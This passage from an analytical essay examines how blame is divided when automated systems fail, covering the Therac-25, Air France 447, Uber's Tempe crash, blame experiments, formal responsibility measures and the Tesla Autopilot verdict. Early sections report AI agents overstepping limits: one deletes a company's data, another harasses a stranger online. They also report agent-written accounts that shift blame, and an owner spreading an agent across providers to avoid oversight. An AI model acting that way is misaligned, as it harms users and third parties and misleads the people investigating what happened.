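If PocketOS had stored its token more carefully, it would have protected only itself and its customers, whereas the 48-hour delay Railway introduced protected everyone who used the service. Cobbe, Veale and Singh stress that large suppliers tend to set the terms and that smaller customers can do little but accept them. That is a good reason to hold suppliers responsible for their default settings, even when a customer made the last mistake.

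The developer of the hospital's drug-ordering agent may have built it on another company's language model. If that company changes the model, the agent may behave differently even though the developer has changed nothing, and the hospital's tests will be out of date. The hospital may have no contract with the company that made the change.

Someone can also deliberately exploit the limits on what each company sees. The owner of the Matplotlib agent switched between models from several providers so that no single company would see everything the agent was doing. Shambaugh pointed out to Weiss that both the tool and the model can be open source, in which case no central company could have imposed limits on the agent.

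### What is new

Much of this is familiar from earlier computer failures. Engineers had long given tokens too many permissions and stored backups beside the originals, and a badly written script could have deleted the same volume just as quickly. PocketOS depended on more companies than the Therac-25 did, and agents can work faster and at greater scale than people, but these are differences of degree. The anonymity of the Matplotlib agent's owner is also a difference of degree. People attacked strangers online under false names long before AI agents existed, although Shambaugh fears that one person with a hundred agents could now attack thousands.

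An AI agent does seem to differ in kind from older links in one way, because it can select an action that no person chose or specified. In older chains, the link that selected an action was normally a person, and an investigator could ask that person why. If it was a machine, somebody had specified what it would do, and an investigator could in principle find the instruction, as AECL eventually did in the Therac-25's software. At PocketOS, no person chose to delete the data and no programmer had written an instruction to delete it, so the question of who decided to delete it has no answer. It is more useful to ask who gave the agent the power to delete the data, and that question has several answers, all of them people or companies.

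The law has long held keepers responsible for what their animals do, which is a partial precedent for AI agents. A dog also chooses what to do and cannot explain itself. One reader of The Shamblog compared the agent's owner to somebody who leaves a gun where a monkey can find it. But people don't put animals in charge of databases or give them written safety rules, and animals' behavior is roughly predictable.

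An agent can also produce arguments about who is to blame. The PocketOS agent generated a text that put all the blame on itself, which could suit every company involved. The Matplotlib agent posted a comment arguing that its owner was less responsible because the instruction to behave better had come only after the attack. The Therac-25's "Malfunction 54" message gave operators almost no information, but nobody treated it as testimony. Investigators need to check an agent's account against logs and settings, as they would any other output. Some laws now stop companies from using "the AI did it" as a defence, and companies should not be able to revive that defence by citing an agent's written confession.

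Crane wants services to require confirmation before they delete anything important, in a form that an agent cannot supply itself. This would put a person's choice back into the chain. But if that person cannot follow what the agent is doing, the result is a responsibility vacuum, in which nobody has both the authority to make the decision and the capacity to understand it, even though the log would show who confirmed it.

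## How blame settles on the operator

Crane's remedy for the PocketOS deletion was to make a person confirm every dangerous command. That person might prevent some accidents, but would also be the easiest to blame for any that still happened.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, its operator can take the blame despite having had only limited control over what it did. Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to absorb the impact and protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects "the integrity of the technological system" at the operator's expense.

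Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, developed the idea partly from the history of autopilots. Designers automate routine control because machines are usually better at it. They can't plan for every situation, so they keep a person on duty to handle the rest. That person has had little practice and may have only seconds to work out what is wrong. If they fail, their last action is easy to see and describe, while the design decisions that put them in that position may be years old and known only inside a company.

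Regulation reinforces the pattern. American rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for an aircraft's operation, and the wording has stayed the same for decades while software has taken over most of the flying. Regulators also certify an autopilot on its own, as software, and count it as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take control. Elish argues that if the pilot then crashes, only the pilot can officially have failed.

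One of her cases is Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. In March 1979 a valve stuck open and cooling water drained from the reactor. The control room had no gauge that directly measured the water in the reactor, so the operators judged it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the remaining backup pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Within two weeks a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on "human error". Elish points out that this phrase nearly always refers to operators, although it could also cover the people who designed the control room and the managers who ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

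Nobody has to intend this result, and it does not always happen. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25. The *New York Times* attributed its overdoses to a "Computer Mistake" in a headline. She suggests that the operators escaped blame in the press because the accidents became public slowly, after months of inquiry had pointed to the manufacturer. The Therac-25 had also plainly failed to do what its designers intended, whereas the automation at Three Mile Island had largely followed its design.

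That last difference may matter most for AI agents. A developer's instructions may warn that an agent makes mistakes and that a person must check its work. If the agent then drafts a tenfold overdose and a doctor approves the order, the agent has behaved as described and only the doctor has visibly failed.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had blocked the pitot probes, the sensors that measure airspeed. Without a reliable speed reading, the autopilot disconnected and the flight computers switched from "normal law", in which they override any command that would make the plane stall, to "alternate law", in which they do not. A plane stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and pilots recover by pointing the nose down.

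The captain had left the cockpit, and two co-pilots were at the controls. One pulled back on his stick and raised the nose. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, and neither co-pilot called for the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The wings should have met the air at about 3 degrees, but the angle reached 23 degrees and later 41. Neither pilot could feel the other's stick movements, so for a time one pushed forward while the other pulled back. The captain returned but could not sort out the confusion. The plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the probes froze.

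Elish accepts that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover, but the automation made recovery harder. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the readings and the stall warning stopped. If a pilot then lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. Raising the nose again could silence it, even though this made the stall worse.

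France's air accident investigators, the BEA, found other faults in the information shown to the crew. Several of the plane's systems had detected the blocked probes, but their messages described only the effects on those systems, and the crew had no way to connect the messages with the right procedure. Guidance bars on the pilots' displays also pointed the wrong way for escaping a stall, although the BEA was not sure that anyone had followed them.

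Neither co-pilot had been trained to fly the plane by hand at high altitude. According to AVweb, Airbus and Air France had known that the probes were deficient, and the European regulator, EASA, had studied earlier icing incidents and decided not to require their replacement. Air France had started replacing the probes shortly before the crash and finished within ten days after it.

The BEA's list of causes, quoted in AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), included both the iced probes and the pilots' "inappropriate control inputs". Elish complains that American news outlets concentrated on the pilots. CNN waited until the second half of its story to report that Airbus had recognised the probe problem and was starting to replace the parts. She contrasts this coverage with a 1986 newspaper article in which an expert promised that an earlier Airbus's computers would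 protect everyone aboard from "any dumb moves by the pilot".

### The case against Airbus and Air France

The pilots died in the 2009 Rio-Paris crash, and the only defendants in the criminal case were Airbus and Air France. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, but an appeal court sent it to trial two years later. Even the prosecutors then asked the court to clear the companies, and in April 2023 it did. The court found errors of "imprudence" but "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Ten days later the prosecution changed its position and appealed.

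On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter. It held them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, as AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) reports. The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had overlooked the "causal chain within which the pilots' actions occurred". The court fined each company €225,000, the maximum, according to its published key points (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026).

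Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026), a summary of the court's findings, lists four faults by Airbus:

- It did not give crews a message explaining the origin of the failure.
- It had not introduced a stall recovery procedure, though experts believed the plane was still recoverable at 35,000 feet.
- It rated the failure of the probes as "major" when it should have rated it "dangerous", which would have allowed the regulator to order changes and ground the aircraft.
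- It was slow to tell airlines about the risk.

Air France had not trained its pilots properly for this emergency. Its crews had repeatedly met the same icing problem in 2008 and 2009, but the airline had handled their reports badly and never turned them into useful advice for other pilots. The court found that each of the six faults had contributed indirectly, but with certainty, to the situation that killed the passengers and crew.

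Both courts thought the companies had made mistakes, but they disagreed about whether those mistakes had caused the deaths. The appeal court asked why the pilots were so poorly prepared, and so concluded that they had.

The word "solely" is hard to defend as a statement about causes, because the pilots' handling of the plane was also a cause under the test that Porter and colleagues recommend. The word makes more sense as a judgement about who should answer for the crash, because the pilots made the kind of mistakes that the companies should have expected and trained them to avoid. The court's summary rejects the defence that only the pilots' faults caused the accident, without denying that the pilots were at fault.

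The finding about the "major" rating seems the easiest to challenge. After the crash, EASA's test pilots tried out the failure in an Airbus simulator and confirmed that rating. But the BEA's report also explains that crews who train on a known scenario in a simulator do not learn how much surprise can affect them. Test pilots who knew what was coming may have underestimated the danger for the same reason.

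Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court. Airbus (2026) pointed out that the judgment contradicted both the 2019 dismissal and the acquittal. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) reports that a lawyer for the families said another full trial was possible, and puts the fines at a few minutes of either company's revenue.

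Daniele Lamy, who lost her son in the crash and leads the victims' association, said that the pilots had been "rehabilitated". In *Crash du vol AF447* (2026), the pilots' union SNPL, which was a party to the case, welcomed the ruling and called it unacceptable to make pilots alone bear the responsibility. But the ruling took 17 years, and some of those who could have prevented the crash have still not had to answer for it in court. The BEA found that inspections by France's aviation authority had failed to reveal the two co-pilots' weakness in manual flying, but the authority was not a defendant, and neither was any individual manager at Airbus or Air France.

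### The Uber crash in Tempe

Arizona prosecutors charged the operator and not the company. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was behind the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency.

Elish, writing before the investigation finished, describes how quickly attention turned to Vasquez. Within days, websites and television channels were repeating two video clips, one of the road ahead and one of Vasquez looking down and then gasping. Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber "would likely not be at fault" but did not rule out charges against the driver.

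Two months later the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published its preliminary findings. Uber's software had failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian. The car, a Volvo, had its own automatic braking system, which was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Elish cites a news report that the Volvo system would probably have stopped the car in time.

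According to the NTSB's final report in 2019, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also recently reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one. Its managers could review recordings of the driver's behavior but rarely did.

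The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her personal phone. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and a lack of measures against automation complacency, which is people's tendency to pay less attention when they monitor a system that is usually right. It attributed all three failures to the company's inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired and Arizona's weak oversight of self-driving tests as contributing causes.

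This division between a probable cause and contributing ones makes it easy for headline writers to name only the driver. But the NTSB also criticised Uber at length, and it found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the force of the collision, so the division does not show that the NTSB made the driver a scapegoat.

The criminal proceedings were more one-sided, and nobody at Uber other than Vasquez was charged over the death. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging the company, which had already settled with members of Herzberg's family. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

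### Experiments on who gets the blame

Elish relies on a few well-known accidents and the headlines about them, so her article cannot show how often operators get too much of the blame. Psychologists have tested part of the idea by describing invented accidents and varying who is involved.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, April 2026) reports four online experiments with 1,801 participants. Each participant read about a two-member team that processed bank loans, in which a person worked with either an AI system or a human colleague. The team made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay, and participants could not tell from the text which member was at fault. They divided responsibility between the two members on a slider from 0 to 100, where 100 placed all of it on the person.

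| Experiment | Whose responsibility | With an AI partner | With a human partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302 participants) | Participant's own | 47.8 | 40.8 |
| 2 (602), serious harm | An employee's | 64.6 | 51.4 |
| 2, minor harm | An employee's | 65.0 | 53.8 |
| 3 (296) | Participant's own | 58.9 | 48.5 |
| 4 (601) | Another person's | 64.1 | 55.1 |
| 4 | Participant's own | 55.6 | 45.3 |

People assigned between 7 and about 14 points more responsibility to the human when the partner was an AI, even when they themselves were the human. (For serious harm in the second experiment, the paper gives the difference as both 13.17 and 14.17.) People also disagreed more about teams that included an AI. In the serious-harm case, their answers were about twice as spread out as they were for two human employees.

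Nyilasy and colleagues think people hold the human responsible because an AI seems less free to choose what it does. In the second experiment, participants' ratings of each team member's autonomy statistically accounted for about 5 points of the 12-point difference. This is suggestive, but participants rated autonomy after assigning responsibility, so some may have adjusted one answer to justify the other. The researchers did not preregister the studies, which would have publicly fixed their predictions and analysis in advance. The slider also did not let participants blame both members fully, or blame the bank.

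Other experiments seem to show the opposite. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) summarises several. Franklin and colleagues (2021) and Mei and colleagues (2025) found that people blamed humans less than self-driving systems, and Brailsford and colleagues (2025) found that people gave AI systems more of the responsibility in everyday collaboration. But the findings vary with the setting. Qiao and colleagues (2025) found little difference in healthcare, while Stuart and Kneer (2021) found that people blamed a robot on a farm less than a human or a company that made the same decision.

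Carro and Lagnado's own five studies, published in March 2026, help to explain the disagreement. In the first, 50 people read about a user who asked an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking into bank accounts. Participants rated the user and the AI on separate scales, so they could blame both. On average they gave the AI 78 out of 100 for blame and the user 45. Later studies varied the instruction and then swapped the roles, so that an AI instructed a human. The average ratings for blame were roughly as follows:

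| Who gave the instruction | What it was | Who did the hacking | Blame for the instructor | Blame for the hacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Make money by hacking | AI | 87 | 47 |
| Human | Make money | AI | 50 | 74 |
| AI | Make money by hacking | Human | 57 | 87 |
| AI | Make money | Human | 25 | 94 |

When the user gave an innocent instruction, people blamed the AI more because it had chosen the crime. But a human in either role received more blame than an AI in the same role. People also seemed more willing to excuse an AI for following orders. An AI that hacked accounts on explicit instructions scored 47 for blame, while a human who did the same scored 87.

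The two sets of results are compatible. Carro and Lagnado told participants exactly what the AI had done, and in some versions it had plainly done the worst thing in the story. Nyilasy and colleagues left open who had made the mistake. They also compared humans who had an AI partner with humans who had a human partner, so their result does not mean that people blamed the human more than the AI. In their first experiment, participants with an AI partner put slightly less than half of the responsibility on themselves. Together, the experiments suggest that people blame a machine when they know it chose to do something wrong, but expect more of a human when the facts are unclear.

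Carro and Lagnado also found that the number of parties in a story affects how much people blame the user. When they divided the AI into a language model and a tool that carried out its plans, blame for the user who had given the innocent instruction fell from 50 to 28, though the user had acted the same way. Adding the AI's developer to the story also made people see that user as less of a cause, but barely changed their judgement of the AI. If readers of real news react the same way, a report that mentions only a car and its driver will make the driver look worse than one that also describes the company's decisions.

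These judgements are about short fictional stories, none of which involves an operator whose employer had asked them to watch a machine for hours. They support Elish's claim that people readily hold a human responsible for a shared failure, but they do not test whether an employer escapes blame as a result.

### Operators who are at fault

Elish does not use the idea of a moral crumple zone to excuse every operator. She writes that operators' actions undoubtedly helped cause the accident at Three Mile Island and made it worse. She also thinks it is reasonable to hold people accountable, because a machine cannot answer to society in a way that serves justice.

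Uber put a driver in its test car because the software was not ready to drive alone. Herzberg had no contract with Uber and no say in the test, and once the software failed, her safety depended on Vasquez. If safety drivers knew they would never be held responsible for looking at their phones, some would probably look more often. The public would then lose a protection it badly needed, because Uber had provided so little else.

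Excusing every operator would also be condescending, because it treats them as parts of a machine. Operators sometimes notice what designers missed, as the one at Tyler did. If we praise them for using good judgement, it would be odd to say they can't be blamed for using bad judgement.

But the threat of punishment can only influence what people can control. It might persuade a driver to leave her phone in her bag, but it is much less likely to keep her alert through hours when nothing happens. It could not have taught the Air France pilots to fly by hand at high altitude. Nyilasy and colleagues warn that employees who work with AI may already take on too much responsibility, and that an organisation that blames them for a fault in the model may learn the wrong lesson from it.

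Sometimes the best solution is to avoid creating the operator's job. According to Elish, Google changed the direction of its self-driving programme after concluding that it could not reasonably solve the "handoff problem", in which a car does nearly all the driving but a person must take over when something unusual happens.

### Telling a scapegoat from a culpable operator

An operator can be at fault and still take blame that belongs to someone else. A useful test therefore has to examine the operator's conduct separately from what happened to everyone else. It could consist of these questions:

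1. Given what the operator could see, the time available and their training, could they realistically have prevented the harm?
2. Did they neglect something they knew the job required and were able to do, or did they fail at a task for which nobody had prepared them?
3. Who else knew, or should have known, that the operator might fail, and had the power to do something about it?
4. Have those people or organisations had to explain themselves and face consequences in proportion to their part?

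The operator is culpable if they could have prevented the harm but neglected to do so. If they could not, or if they failed only because nobody had prepared them, blaming them makes them a scapegoat. A culpable operator becomes a partial scapegoat if others who share the fault never have to answer for it. Investigators can check their judgment of the operator's conduct by asking whether a competent colleague in the same position would have done the same.

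The pilots of Air France 447 had enough height to recover, and lowering the nose in a stall is a basic part of flying. That counts against them, particularly for the 54 seconds when the stall warning sounded continuously. But they were trying to understand the emergency with contradictory displays and no training for it. They made serious errors, yet the evidence for calling them culpable is weak. Airbus and Air France had months or years to act on earlier incidents, while the pilots had about four minutes. Public accounts that blamed only the pilots made them scapegoats. The appeal ruling largely corrects this, though it leaves out the regulators.

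Vasquez does worse on the questions about her own conduct. Uber paid her mainly to watch the road, which took no rare skill. Elish mentions that it was unclear at first whether she had been looking at the screen for monitoring the car, which would have been a good excuse. The NTSB found that she had been looking at her own phone, which removes most of that excuse. Hours of uneventful driving make her lapse easier to understand, but she was still culpable.

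Vasquez was also partly a scapegoat. Uber had removed the second person who might have noticed the phone or the pedestrian, and it seldom checked what its drivers were doing. It had also switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking without an adequate substitute. Uber faced an NTSB investigation and reached a settlement, but only Vasquez has a criminal conviction. Convicting her did not prevent Arizona from also requiring someone at Uber to explain those decisions in court. A civil jury can assign each side a percentage of the fault, as one in Florida did in 2025 for Tesla and a driver using its Autopilot.

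## Dividing responsibility by degree

The Florida jury had no formula for dividing fault between Tesla and the driver. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, introduced a formula for the narrower question of how close each person's act came to deciding the outcome. They illustrate it with an election. Under the test of causation that Porter and colleagues recommend, every vote for the winner is a cause of the victory, whether the result is 11–0 or 6–5. Yet a winning voter in the 6–5 election seems more responsible, because the candidate would have lost without that vote.

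### How close an act came to being decisive

A person's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for that person's act alone to decide the outcome. Anything that was not a cause gets 0. In the 6–5 election, k is 0, so each of the winner's six supporters has a degree of 1. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have had to switch sides before any one vote mattered, so each voter has a degree of 1/6.

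In the hospital case, the order had to get past the doctor, the pharmacist and the nurse. Any of them could have stopped it alone, so each has a degree of 1. Adding more checks would leave everyone's degree at 1 as long as each checker could still stop the order alone.

Now suppose the hospital releases a drug when any two of the three approve it, and all three approve the overdose. If the doctor alone had refused, the other two approvals would still have been enough. Her decision would have mattered only if one of the other two had refused, so k is 1 and her degree of responsibility is 1/2.

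| Approvals needed | Approvals given | k | Degree for each person who approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Any two | 3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Any two | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Any one | 3 | 2 | 1/3 |

Every row involves three people, so the dilution comes from how many approvals the hospital could have done without. The approval rule also affects safety. If each person independently misses one dangerous order in ten, requiring all three approvals lets through one dangerous order in 1,000, while requiring only two lets through 28. Requiring all three is therefore safer, and it leaves each person fully responsible when a dangerous order gets through. But it also lets one over-cautious person hold up a drug the patient needs.

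When all three must approve, their degrees of responsibility add up to 3. This fits Baum and colleagues' view that one person's responsibility does not reduce anyone else's.

The six managers who each raised the quota by 25 approvals can each truthfully say that their own increase made no difference, but the formula still assigns each of them some responsibility. Suppose the doctor needed two and a half minutes to notice the wrong dose. At 300 approvals a shift, she had two minutes for each one. Undoing one increase would have given her only 11 seconds more, while undoing three would have given her two minutes and 40 seconds in total. Each manager's increase therefore becomes decisive once two others are undone, which gives each manager a degree of responsibility of 1/3.

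People seem to judge shared responsibility in roughly this way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on how people explain events, describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado that used a triangle-counting game. Chockler and Halpern's model predicted participants' judgements of individuals in a group better than either a simple counterfactual test or a rule based on how far each player's count was from the right answer.

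The model can still give odd results. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch and another dumps 100, and the porch collapses because it can bear only 999. Chockler and Halpern give both people a degree of 1/2. By their own definition it should be 1, since removing either load would have kept the porch standing. Either way, both people get the same degree, though the first seems more responsible. Chockler and Halpern propose giving heavier contributions more weight, but their weighted formula still gives both people a 1 here. They also concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for what they measure.

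### Blame and expectations

A person's act can be decisive even if she had no reason to expect it to be. Chockler and Halpern illustrate this with a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

Degree of blame is the degree of responsibility a person should expect, given what she believes before she acts. To calculate it, take each situation she considers possible, multiply her degree of responsibility in that situation by the probability she gives it, and add up the results. Suppose the doctor believes that one order in 1,000 is dangerous and that later checks catch 90% of the dangerous ones. If she approves an order without looking, the sum is:

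| What she thinks may happen | Probability | Her responsibility for an injury | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The order is safe | 0.999 | 0 | 0 |
| It is dangerous, and a later check catches it | 0.0009 | 0 | 0 |
| It is dangerous, and the later checks miss it | 0.0001 | 1 | 0.0001 |

A blame of 0.0001 seems very low for a doctor who did not look, partly because it covers only a single click. If she approves all 300 orders in a shift this way, by her own figures she should expect to injure a patient about once every 33 shifts.

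The manager's decision affects every approval made under the quota, about 110,000 a year if the hospital has one doctor on this duty every day. Suppose the manager believes the same figures, knows that doctors at this pace approve everything, and knows that they would catch the errors if they had more time. The manager should then expect about 11 injuries a year, and their blame for somebody getting hurt is close to 1. An investigator who calculates blame only for acts in the approval log would miss this.

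Trust in other people's checks lowers everyone's blame at once. Suppose the doctor, the pharmacist and the nurse each believe that the other two will together catch 90% of dangerous orders, so all three stop checking. Based on these beliefs, each has a blame of about 0.0001 per order. But every dangerous order gets through, so the real risk is 0.001, ten times what any of them expected. If the hospital then adds a software check that staff believe will catch 99% of the remaining errors, everyone's blame falls a hundredfold, even if the software catches nothing.

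Chockler and Halpern allow for this by letting a court replace what a person believed with what she should have believed. In their example, a doctor prescribes a drug that kills a patient with high blood pressure. If she had no idea the drug was dangerous for such patients, her blame is 0. But a lawyer may argue that the medical literature documents the risk and that she should have measured the patient's blood pressure. By that standard, her blame is high. If the three clinicians should have known that nobody else was looking, each one's blame rises to 0.001. The calculation works with either set of beliefs, so it cannot settle the dispute between Zimmerman and his critics over whether people are to blame for what they never thought about.

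The choice of beliefs matters even more after an accident. Once the patient is injured, everybody knows that the order was dangerous and that the later checks missed it. Judged by those beliefs, the doctor's blame for the same click is 1 instead of 0.0001. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have treated three sets of beliefs as relevant: those the person had, those she should have had, and those she had afterwards.

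### Responsibility for a gap

Jiang and Naumov (2025) use a stricter test in *Higher-Order Responsibility*. They hold a person responsible for a harm only if she could have prevented it no matter what anyone else did. This test can leave nobody responsible, as in the responsibility voids that Braham and van Hees studied.

In Jiang and Naumov's example, 15 kg of a pollutant is enough to kill the fish in a river, and two factories have 20 kg each. Factory A decides first and dumps its pollutant. Factory B knows this and dumps its own. B is not responsible, because it could no longer save the fish. A is not responsible either, because B might have killed them even if A had held back. But in that case B could have saved the fish, so it would have been responsible if it killed them. A is therefore responsible for nobody being responsible, which Jiang and Naumov call second-order responsibility.

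Their everyday example is a conference paper that nobody reviews. If the chair assigned it to a reviewer, the reviewer is responsible; otherwise the chair is. By the same reasoning, if nobody was assigned to test the hospital's software update, whoever should have assigned the testing is responsible.

If the chair falls ill and has no replacement, there is a gap at the second order too. But Jiang and Naumov prove that if n parties act one after another, each acting only once and knowing the earlier choices, somebody is always responsible at order n or lower.

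Checking an arrangement for gaps in advance can be very hard. Jiang and Naumov prove that deciding whether responsibility up to order d closes every gap is "Π<sub>2d+1</sub>-complete". The symbol Π marks levels of the polynomial hierarchy, which ranks kinds of problem by difficulty. Each level adds another switch between "for every" and "there is", as in asking whether, for every choice A makes, there is a choice B could make that works for every choice C makes. First-order gaps are at the third level, and each further order adds two levels. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any at its level, and nobody knows a fast general method for problems this hard. The difficulty hardly matters for three clinicians, whose three yes-or-no decisions have only eight combinations. But a hospital that connected many AI agents could easily have thirty such decisions, with more than a billion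 combinations.

The test also has a worrying bias when checks come one after another. Any operator who had the power to say no counts as responsible, and possibly nobody else does, much as in Elish's moral crumple zone. The doctor, the pharmacist and the nurse could each have stopped the overdose whatever the others did, so all three are responsible. The manager is not, because a lower quota would not have guaranteed that the doctor noticed the error. Since there is no first-order gap, second-order responsibility never comes up.

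### Taking chance and ability into account

A method that allows for chance is easier on operators who had little ability to prevent the harm. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, describe two self-driving cars approaching an icy junction. Neither brakes, and they crash. Had they braked, the first car would have had an 80% chance of stopping and the second a 40% chance. The risk of a crash depends on which of them tries:

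| Which cars brake | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| Neither | 100% |
| Only the first | 20% |
| Only the second | 60% |
| Both | 12% |

Mu and Najib divide responsibility with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages the difference each party makes over every order in which the parties could join. The first car's failure to brake raises the risk of a crash from 12% to 60% if the second car brakes, and from 20% to 100% if the second car doesn't. The average of these two increases, 48 and 80 percentage points, gives the first car a responsibility of 0.64. The same calculation gives the second car 0.24. The remaining 0.12 belongs to neither, because the cars might have crashed even if both had braked.

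The same arithmetic works for a pharmacist with enough time to catch 80% of dangerous orders and a hurried doctor who could catch 40%. If neither checks an order, the pharmacist's degree of responsibility is 0.64 and the doctor's is 0.24. This seems fairer than assigning each of them a 1, provided that somebody also looks into why the doctor was hurried.

Mu and Najib say they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility. They want AI agents to consider both their likely share of responsibility and the rewards they are pursuing when choosing what to do. Their method for calculating stable choices needs a manageable amount of memory but may take impractically long.

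### Benavides v. Tesla

American juries often divide responsibility under comparative fault, a rule that adjusts what each party pays or recovers according to its share of the fault. The shares must add up to 100%, unlike Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe then struck two people standing beside it, according to a pre-trial order of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

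McGee had already settled with the victims' side and was not a defendant at the trial. In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the responsibility on him and 33% on Tesla. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla’s “Nuclear” Verdict* (2025), a law firm's commentary, and Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) give the figures behind the award:

| | Full amount | Tesla's part |
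|---|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides Leon's death | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Compensation for Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | about $243 million |

Tesla does not owe the other $86 million of compensation, so the victims' side bears whatever part of it McGee's settlement did not cover. Under joint and several liability, another common American rule, they could have claimed the full compensation from either Tesla or McGee. Chockler and Halpern give the example of two children whose stones hit a $100 bottle together. Each child's degree of responsibility is 1/2, but if one has no money, the owner can recover the whole $100 from the other.

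Punitive damages make up more than four-fifths of what Tesla owes, and the jury did not reduce them to match Tesla's share of the fault. According to Hanson Bridgett, the jury had to find clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence to award them.

The victims' lawyers argued that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had made drivers inattentive by exaggerating what the system could do. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, the main complaints about the design were that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not meant for and did too little to keep them attentive. The argument about exaggeration also raises a problem for the jury's percentages. If Tesla's marketing helped make McGee careless, Tesla's conduct caused part of his 67%, just as the quota partly caused the doctor's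 haste.

Tesla (2025) asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that the car was not defective and that McGee was the sole cause. It added that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". In a ruling made public on 20 February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict, finding that the evidence amply supported it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce still listed the case as pending in August 2026.

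In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the business federation and three other trade associations support Tesla. They object that the victims' case depended on three features the car lacked:

- a block on using Autopilot in that area
- a camera to check that the driver was watching the road
- automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane

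They argue that these features were not standard in 2019, that no car then on sale would have prevented the crash, and that McGee overrode the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator. In their view, the jury judged a 2019 car with hindsight and punished Tesla for including one safety feature without adding others. They also cite *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 case in which a Florida appeal court rejected punitive damages on what they call nearly identical facts.

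The warning about hindsight is fair, because a jury that knows how a crash happened can easily think of a feature that would have stopped it. But the brief describes the missing features as "not widely available", and Tesla may still have been able to build them. Tesla may also have needed safeguards that a maker of ordinary cars did not, since it was selling a system that could make it easier for drivers to stop paying attention.

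Tesla's supporters also use the percentages to attack the punitive damages. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the award has no legal basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. This argument is weak as it stands, because the driver's recklessness does not show how Tesla behaved. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations after a researcher recovered crash data whose existence Tesla had denied to the victims' side. According to Hanson Bridgett, the court also called the victims' lawyers "misleading" for quoting Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, out of context.

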